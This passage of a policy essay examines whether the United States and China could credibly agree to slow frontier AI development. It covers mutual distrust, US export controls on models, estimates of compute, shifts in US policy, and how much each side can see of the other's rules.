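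Governments can agree about risks without agreeing to give anything up. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments promised that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is far less likely to accept a constraint on its AI development. Chinese leaders have had no scare over AI comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Council notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until that crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months.

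### Whether the United States would keep its side

Chinese leaders would have to judge American promises by the same standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If Chinese officials reason the same way, each government's doubt about the other is enough to prevent an agreement that both might prefer.

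The US government has shown that it can restrict its own companies. In 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Like China's registration system, these measures applied to release. To enforce a limit on development, American regulators would also need authority over training and internal use. They would first need to decide what to enforce. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice.

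Public opinion might support a limit. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Some analysts also believe that the United States could risk starting alone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win the race if America slows down misread China's capabilities.

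If they are right, the US government could make its promise more believable by restricting its own laboratories first. But if the American lead were secure enough to allow this, China would be in second place, which Goldstein and Salib say it will not accept. Parrack considers the possibility that export controls fail, or that China pools its compute when American companies cannot. In Gan's main example, a leader that stopped completely while its rival continued would lose its lead after 12 months.

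The weakest part of an American promise may be its durability. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety after returning to office. In August 2025, his administration let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). A year later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as split between making deals with China and strictly enforcing export controls. Trump also left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. The Senate could ratify an AI treaty by a two-thirds vote, but a later president might still leave it.

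Outsiders can see more of what happens in the United States than in China, so a large forbidden project would probably be harder to keep secret in the United States. Companies there face journalists, lawsuits and congressional inquiries, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But the Trump administration has not published the rules of its system for reviewing frontier models. The administration calls the system voluntary, while the Center for American Progress says it is effectively licensing. Campaigners have sued to see the rules.

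China's state broadcaster, CCTV, made use of this before the September talks, saying that the United States must first prove that its rules bind its own companies. It suggested third-party audits. The demand was partly a debating point, but a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to repeat it, because Chinese officials cannot read the American rules on frontier models, just as American officials cannot read Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips.
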